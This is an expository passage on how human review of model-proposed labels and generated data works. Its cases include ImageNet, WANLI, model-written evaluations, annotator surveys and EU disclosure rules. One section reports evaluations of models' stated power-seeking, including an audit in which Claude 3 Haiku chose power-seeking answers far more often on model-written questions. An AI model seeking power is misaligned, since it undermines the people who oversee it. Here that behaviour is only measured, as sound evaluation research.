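The same group has since relabelled the whole validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026). They trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups and let them revise the definitions. They estimate that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the images need more than one label, compared with 11% to 22% in four earlier studies.

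The last figure depends heavily on the instructions, because nobody can label a picture completely until someone decides which objects count. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to mark every object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. They changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first viewing.

The annotators again worked with proposals, in this case an image model's top 20 guesses, with example pictures, and boxes that another model had drawn around possible objects. Volkov and colleagues say the predictions helped people spot things they would have missed, but acknowledge that the predictions may also nudge people towards certain labels.

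### Who won the disputes with GPT-4o

Part of this project tested the annotators against a language model that can read images. In Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, the researchers returned to 2,972 images on which their annotators had rejected the original ImageNet label. GPT-4o gave a usable answer that conflicted with the annotators' on about half of these. Annotators then looked at the images again and saw four answers in random order, without their sources: GPT-4o's, their own team's, ImageNet's and another image model's. The disputes ended as follows:

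| Second decision | Images with one label from the first round | Images with several labels from the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside the earlier label | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Kept at least part of the earlier label and rejected GPT-4o's | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The August paper is too generous to the annotators when it says that they accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases and were right to disagree in the other half. Among images with one label, they completely abandoned their own earlier answer in 50.6% of disputes, sometimes for GPT-4o's answer and sometimes for a third one. Although the annotators were trained and knew ImageNet's problems well, their first corrections were clearly not a reliable standard.

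The table also can't show who was right, because no outside expert settled the disputes. After the second round, GPT-4o's measured accuracy on all 2,972 images rose from 34% to 55%, although its answers hadn't changed. Much of that rise may come from annotators correcting mistakes. But they had just seen GPT-4o's answers, and a suggestion can anchor people even when they don't know its source. The images were also unusually hard, and the disputes covered only about 5% of the images in the classes the team had relabelled by then, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

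### WANLI: free to label, discouraged from rewriting

For *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), a model wrote the items and people labelled them, whereas in ImageNet people checked labels for existing pictures. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither.

Crowdworkers wrote sentences for an earlier dataset, MultiNLI, and fell into habits that a model could exploit. Liu and colleagues picked out MultiNLI examples on which a model's predictions had varied during training, and grouped each with four others that seemed to need the same kind of reasoning. They then had GPT-3 write more examples like those in each group. Given a group about percentages that add up to 100, GPT-3 wrote a pair of sentences in which 1% of the seats were vacant and 99% were occupied.

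A filter then kept the half of the new examples on which the older model had been least settled. For each example x, it computed the standard deviation of the model's probability for a label y across the saved stages of training, and took the largest value over the three labels:

σ(x) = max over y of SD[p₁(y | x), p₂(y | x), ...].

The example would score high if the probability of "implies" went from 0.2 to 0.7 and back to 0.4, and low if it stayed near 0.99 while the other two probabilities stayed near zero.

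Two workers reviewed each of the 118,724 examples that remained. They could discard an example, revise it or leave it alone, and they chose one of the three labels without a suggestion from GPT-3. The final dataset has 107,885 examples, of which only 3.54% contain a revision. About three quarters of the revisions were small, leaving the sentence between one word shorter and two words longer, and usually fixed awkward phrasing or an unclear reference.

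The low revision rate may understate how many of GPT-3's sentences had problems. The researchers kept a revision only if both workers had revised the example, so a problem that one worker fixed and the other overlooked stayed in. They had also asked for minimal changes, because they thought the model wrote with more variety than people did. In pilot studies, workers with more freedom had often brought back the same habits that made MultiNLI too easy.

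People had much more influence on the labels. The groups shown to GPT-3 were balanced among the three labels, but workers marked only 15% of the finished examples as contradictions. GPT-3 was evidently poor at writing contradictions, and using the intended labels without review would have hidden this.

On the examples that neither worker revised, the two workers' labels agreed with a Cohen's κ of 0.60. Given the mix of labels in WANLI, that means they gave the same answer on roughly three quarters of these examples. When they disagreed, the researchers chose one of their labels at random, so the final label hides the disagreement. Many of these cases had no clear answer. For example, people can reasonably differ on whether saying crime has fallen by "almost half" contradicts the claim that it has not fallen by half.

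Liu and colleagues trained the same model on either WANLI or MultiNLI and tested it on eight other datasets. The WANLI version did better on all eight, by 11 percentage points on one and 9 on another, though it had about a quarter as many training examples. It also did better on most of them than a model trained on WANLI and MultiNLI together.

The model's own writing habits also ended up in the data. A simple classifier given only the second sentence of each pair, which shouldn't be enough to find the answer, was right 41.6% of the time on a balanced version of WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI, compared with 33% for guessing. Words such as "second" and "was" also predicted the label in WANLI, for no obvious reason. Workers could not have noticed these patterns from a single pair of sentences.

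### Test questions that people only rated

People had less to do in the third case. Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) reported that crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels on test questions that a language model had written. The questions were meant to measure a model's stated views and goals, such as whether it says it wants more power.

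Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) describe 154 such datasets. For most of them, a model wrote thousands of statements that a certain kind of person would agree or disagree with. A second model then kept the statements whose labels it was most confident about, up to 500 of each kind. Finally, three crowdworkers rated each item in a sample of at least 100 per dataset. Across 133 datasets, most raters found the label correct for 95.5% of items, and the average relevance score was 4.4 out of 5.

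For 16 further topics related to the risks of advanced AI, the researchers also paid crowdworkers to write questions, so that raters could compare them with the model-written ones. The model-written questions did nearly as well on both label accuracy and relevance. The raters found 93% of the model-written labels correct, compared with 97% of the human-written ones, and the relevance scores were 4.13 and 4.39.

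Perez and colleagues give an example of a flaw that such ratings can miss. They had a model write statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject, and it produced statements such as "I support slavery". A rater asked whether Parfit would reject that can only answer yes. The label is right, but almost everyone would reject the statement, so a set of such items measures ordinary decency and very little that is specific to Parfit.

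A later audit suggests that something similar may have happened on a larger scale. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a project from a 2024 training programme for AI safety researchers, tested newer models on the human-written and model-written questions for the 16 risk topics. In the most extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The average gap across topics was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

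Wrong labels can't explain a gap of 63 points if they are as rare as the raters found. Suppose a model would choose the power-seeking answer to a share t of questions in either set, and a random share ε of the labels is reversed. The measured rate is then t + ε(1 − 2t). With ε at 7% in one set and 3% in the other, the two rates can differ by at most 4 points. The questions in the two sets must have been about different things, or been put in very different ways, even though the raters judged nearly all of them relevant and correctly labelled.

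The audit also found wrong answer keys, missing answer choices and hints about the expected answer. But the auditors didn't treat the human-written questions as the standard. Those questions also had many faults, and a judge model from another company gave them an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, against 8.1 for the model-written ones. When the auditors generated new questions with a stronger model and steered it towards the topics people had written about, the gap shrank to 2 or 3 points, so topic probably accounts for a good part of the original difference. A rater who sees one question at a time can't judge which topics are missing.

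### What the proposals made possible and what they fixed

On a favourable reading of these histories, the datasets wouldn't otherwise exist. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind while labelling a million photographs. In 2009, ImageNet already had over 3 million labelled images, while other collections had tens of thousands. GPT-3 gave WANLI more useful variety than human writers had given MultiNLI. Perez and colleagues expanded a test of gender bias from 60 sentences to about 3,000, and the larger version gave similar results with much less statistical uncertainty.

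The critical reading is that the proposals settled most questions before anyone was hired to answer them. How far this is true varies with what people could change:

| Dataset | What people could do | What the proposal had already settled |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original | Keep or drop an image | Its label |
| ImageNet, later versions | Choose among several labels | Most of the options |
| WANLI | Choose the label, edit lightly or discard | The subject and nearly all the wording |
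| Model-written evaluations | Rate a sample | Which questions the test contains |

Both readings are partly right, but the second is more useful for deciding how far to trust a dataset. Human approval was most valuable when people had a real choice, as with WANLI's labels, and least valuable when they couldn't change the part that was wrong. The ImageNet studies also suggest that working without proposals is rarely practical, since every large relabelling described here used candidates from models. Showing several candidates at once still limits people, but it lets them reject the first without having to think of a better one.

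Case histories can't establish how much of the damage came from confirmation. ImageNet also had overlapping classes, untrained workers and a dated vocabulary, and no one built a second ImageNet from the same photographs with a different question. Tsipras and colleagues came closest by varying the question on the same images, but those images had already passed the original check. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to rebuild WANLI with one step removed, so it is unknown whether human review gave them a small or large gain over using GPT-3's intended labels.

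These datasets also received an unusual amount of scrutiny. Thousands of researchers used ImageNet, and Anthropic had human-written questions on the same topics that auditors could compare with the model-written ones. Even so, all the ImageNet corrections described here concern the validation set. Most of the million or so training images still have the labels that a search engine proposed.

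## Interviews, surveys and reporting on the people who check data

Researchers could audit ImageNet and WANLI because their builders published the data and explained how they made it. Companies publish far less about the data behind commercial models, so outsiders depend heavily on what the people who produce and check it are willing to say.

### Practitioners who scroll through samples

Between May and August 2024, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who worked on generative models or products and 10 experts in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States.

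Reading samples was the practitioners' most common check, apparently because few of them could define good generated data precisely enough to test for it. One would generate a dataset and scroll through it to see whether the items made sense and followed the instructions. Another looked at examples every few weeks. Some measured variety by counting the outputs that weren't duplicates, which doesn't show whether the data cover the right range of cases.

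Reading the data works well for finding faults that repeat, as the K2 team also found. One practitioner wanted test prompts that reflected different social and cultural identities, and found that "all the responses were about tacos". The pipeline had been inserting an example that mentioned Mexican food into its instructions.

These teams work with too much text for anyone to read it all. Practitioners described needing thousands of prompts within a few weeks, and one worked at an organisation where dozens of teams evaluated models every week. As an invented example, if 30 teams each produced 2,000 outputs a week and each output took a minute to read, reading them all would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working full time. The teams had started using models partly because they didn't have that many people.

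Rare cases are also hard to check because developers often generate data when real examples are scarce, which leaves reviewers with little to compare the results with. A practitioner in medical imaging needed a doctor's help to judge whether generated images showed conditions with subtle signs. Another used a model to produce synonyms for prompts that had provoked bad behaviour in a chatbot. For "red", the model offered words related to blood as well as colours. The practitioner thought it could also have produced political or racist terms, and didn't know whether the data contained any.

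A few practitioners ran small studies with experts, or trained a model on a small generated set to see how the model behaved. One team accepted items when the generator's own confidence was above 90%, though the practitioner who described this recognised it was circular. Another practitioner admitted that colleagues were putting off validation because of deadlines.

The interviewers couldn't compare these accounts with the actual data. The admissions are still believable, because people have little reason to exaggerate how casually they check their own work. But nineteen volunteers can't show how common each practice is, and they were describing work with the models of 2024.

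### What papers leave out

Published research gives a broader view of how people label data, but with large gaps. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025, which described 2,667 annotation tasks:

| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment of annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
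| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers usually report how many items people labelled, but seldom the exact instructions those people followed. Papers that used people to evaluate a model consistently gave less detail than papers that built a dataset, although these evaluations often support a paper's main claim. In 2022, the main conferences in the field introduced a checklist for authors that includes questions about annotation. Reporting was already improving before then, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

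Kunilovskaya and colleagues expect papers to report ten details for every task. These include pay and education, but not whether annotators saw a machine suggestion, so a paper could report all ten without revealing whether its labels were independent. Researchers may also train annotators without mentioning it, so a missing detail doesn't mean that they skipped the step.

The audit itself relied on a Gemini model. At least two people independently read each of 41 papers and settled their differences, which cost about €6,300 in staff time. The model's answers matched the agreed ones 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people had matched each other. Running the model on all 1,603 papers in the large collection cost €8,300, whereas reading them by hand would have cost about €250,000 at the same rate per paper as the 41. With that error rate, the percentages can show the large gaps but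 not small differences. They may also be too high for the field as a whole, because the keyword search was more likely to find papers that emphasise annotation.

### Contractors dismissed for using AI

Commercial annotation is harder to study because contractors often can't discuss it publicly. Cox (2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media. Work on such projects can include rating and critiquing ChatGPT's answers to real users.

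Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Some contractors check other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or very fast completion. According to one document, these reviewers are not allowed to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They also can't use AI detectors, which are described there as unreliable, or tell workers what made them suspicious, because knowing the signs would make AI use easier to hide.

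The evidence for the ban is strong. The documents support the contractors' accounts, and Mercor, which had employed two of them, confirmed that it forbids language models and immediately removes anyone it catches using one. The evidence for how many people were dismissed is much weaker. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but Cox gives no count. The contractors were anonymous because they weren't allowed to speak to the press, so readers can't judge how much of the operation each one saw.

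A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted rating answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. Only the contractor's own word supports this, and the article doesn't link it to OpenAI. The contractor doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and in a large project that is probably right. If honest raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, and 5% of raters always choose the worse one, the better answer still wins 76% of comparisons. At those rates, the worse answer would win more often only if saboteurs made up more than 37.5% of the raters. A saboteur could do more harm on a specialised task with only a few raters.

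### Why a company pays for independent answers

A contractor costs far more than a query to a model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that some assignments pay more than $50 an hour. If the contractor pastes the task into a chatbot, the company is paying for an answer it could have generated itself, and the answer may contain no information that its models lack.

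Hidden AI use also weakens the usual protection of asking several people. Suppose three annotators label a yes-or-no item, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong about 10% of the time. If two of them secretly copy the same chatbot, which is wrong only 15% of the time, they always outvote the third. The majority is then wrong 15% of the time, even though two of the three annotators have become more accurate. Average agreement between annotators rises from 68% to 81%, so a developer who relied on agreement would think quality had improved. Deliberate sabotage by a few people doesn't have this effect, because the other annotators usually outvote them.

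In ordinary review, the developer knows that the annotator saw a suggestion, and usually what it was. When annotators hide their use of AI, the dataset records a label as independent even though the annotator accepted or edited a machine suggestion. Nobody can later tell which model made the suggestion or whether the annotator read it. If the developer uses these labels to test a similar model, the score may be inflated, as GPT-4's was in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, but with no sign that anything is wrong. A contractor who asks ChatGPT to compare its own answers with another company's may also introduce ChatGPT's bias toward its own style.

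### How many crowdworkers use AI

Early estimates suggested that crowdworkers often used AI. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), workers summarised text and a classifier was used to detect model-written summaries. The estimated share was 33%, but the task was chosen because language models are particularly good at it. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), one laboratory reported obvious signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions.

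Newer work found that suspected AI use differed widely between survey platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in mid-2025. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, people who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, and anyone who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm individual cases, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

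In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed AI use more directly, through the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They used a language model to identify chats that overlapped with a study and contributed to the person's answers. They found such chats for 1.0% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and the rate did not rise over time.

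| Estimate | How the researchers detected AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2023 | Classifier | 33% of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | Pasted text, or admission | 8% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk | Pasted text, or admission | 84% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues, Prolific | ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions, 68% of workers at least once |

The 68% and the 1% are compatible because the workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and most of them used ChatGPT on very few. 21 people accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. The 1% may be too low, since three quarters of the workers also regularly used other AI services that the study couldn't observe. It may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. Most of this work was quite different from rating chatbot answers, so the figure can't be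 applied to OpenAI's contractors.

Self-reports seem to be a poor guide to how many crowd workers use AI. Xu and Malkin flagged five of their 150 Prolific participants, but none of the 150 admitted using AI, even though the question promised that their answer wouldn't affect their pay. When Sehgal and colleagues asked a separate group of Prolific workers directly, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. Another group reported only how many statements on a list were true, so nobody had to reveal which, and the resulting estimate was 14%, not significantly higher. But about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as in the observed group, the true figure would be at least 43%. The observed workers may have been unusually active, and people may forget a single question they asked years ago, but neither seems likely to explain the whole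 gap.

Researchers also make mistakes when they try to spot AI use themselves. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed model-written answers, and 28 of the 44 mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. But the participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI tended to take longer than the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Six of the 44 had kept the suspicious answers in their data without any special treatment. People worried about the problem were probably more likely to take part in this survey, and nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill it in.

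When AI use is rare, even a fairly good check wrongly flags many honest people. If 1% of 10,000 submissions involve AI, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 288 submissions, 198 of them honest. A worker's record over many tasks is better evidence, and Sehgal and colleagues recommend using it because a small number of people account for most of the AI use. Prolific workers who use AI currently seem to face little risk, since researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the chat itself showed that the study banned AI.

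### A model that scored the annotators

Researchers can also use a model to check the human annotators. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) built a collection of British car advertisements. Annotators, mostly master's students, matched phrases in each advertisement to features in the manufacturer's catalogue for that car. A Gemini model redid all 5,440 of their decisions. The researchers then scored 44 annotator identities by how well they agreed with Gemini and, where two people had done the same items, with each other.

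The researchers had decided in advance to flag an annotator only for poor agreement with both Gemini and other human annotators. Few items had two human annotators, so this rule flagged nobody. The researchers then removed two annotator identities for poor agreement with Gemini alone and replaced all 30 of their decisions with Gemini's answers. One identity had a Cohen's κ of 0.03 with Gemini on 6 decisions, and the other had 0.23 on 24. Pairs of people typically reached 0.64.

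The researchers changed the rule after seeing the results, which would normally be worrying, but people reviewed every affected decision and found that both annotators had clearly misunderstood the task. In one case, the word "Alarm" was matched to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel. Replacing these decisions raised overall agreement between people and Gemini from 0.687 to 0.693, but this isn't evidence of better labels, because some of the decisions counted as human were now Gemini's. The researchers sensibly kept advertisements with replaced decisions out of a test set meant to contain only human decisions.

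Without the manual review, a company that screened its contractors this way could reward the people it means to dismiss. An annotator who is right where the model is wrong loses points, while one who secretly copies the same model's answers gets a nearly perfect score. Disagreement with a model also isn't strong evidence of human error. When Ventirozos and colleagues examined 60 disagreements between the human labels and a smaller model trained on Gemini's labels, only about a third came from faults in the human labels.

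### What disclosure rules ask

European law requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

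In the template, the provider states whether it trained the model on generated data that it made or commissioned, what type of data this was, and which models produced it. Preference labels from a judge model count, because the definition includes AI feedback used in reinforcement learning. But the provider isn't asked how much of the data was generated. For the total amount of text, it ticks one of three ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. The K2 team would tick the same boxes for its 22 trillion tokens, nearly half of them generated, as for a collection of that size with 1% generated text.

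It requires even less information about filters. The section on generated data excludes models used to "clean or enrich data". Another section covers classifiers that remove illegal content, but not data selection meant to make a model more capable. A provider could use a classifier to discard nine tenths of its web text, as FineWeb's educational filter does, without having to mention it.

The template hardly covers human review. Providers must describe datasets that they paid people to label, but the template has no question about whether anyone checked the generated data, how much they checked, or whether annotators saw a model's answer before giving their own. It also doesn't specify where to report a label that a model proposed and a person approved, so a provider could plausibly list it as human-labelled. Providers can add these details voluntarily.

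These omissions partly reflect the template's purpose. The European Commission designed it largely to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights while protecting trade secrets, including exactly how companies curate their data. Momha (2026) notes in *The Urgency of Standards for Synthetic Data* that California has also required developers to disclose their use of generated data since January 2026. Momha argues for standards that would also document the generator, its built-in assumptions and the results of quality checks. But those results would be hard to interpret without knowing whether the checkers had worked independently.
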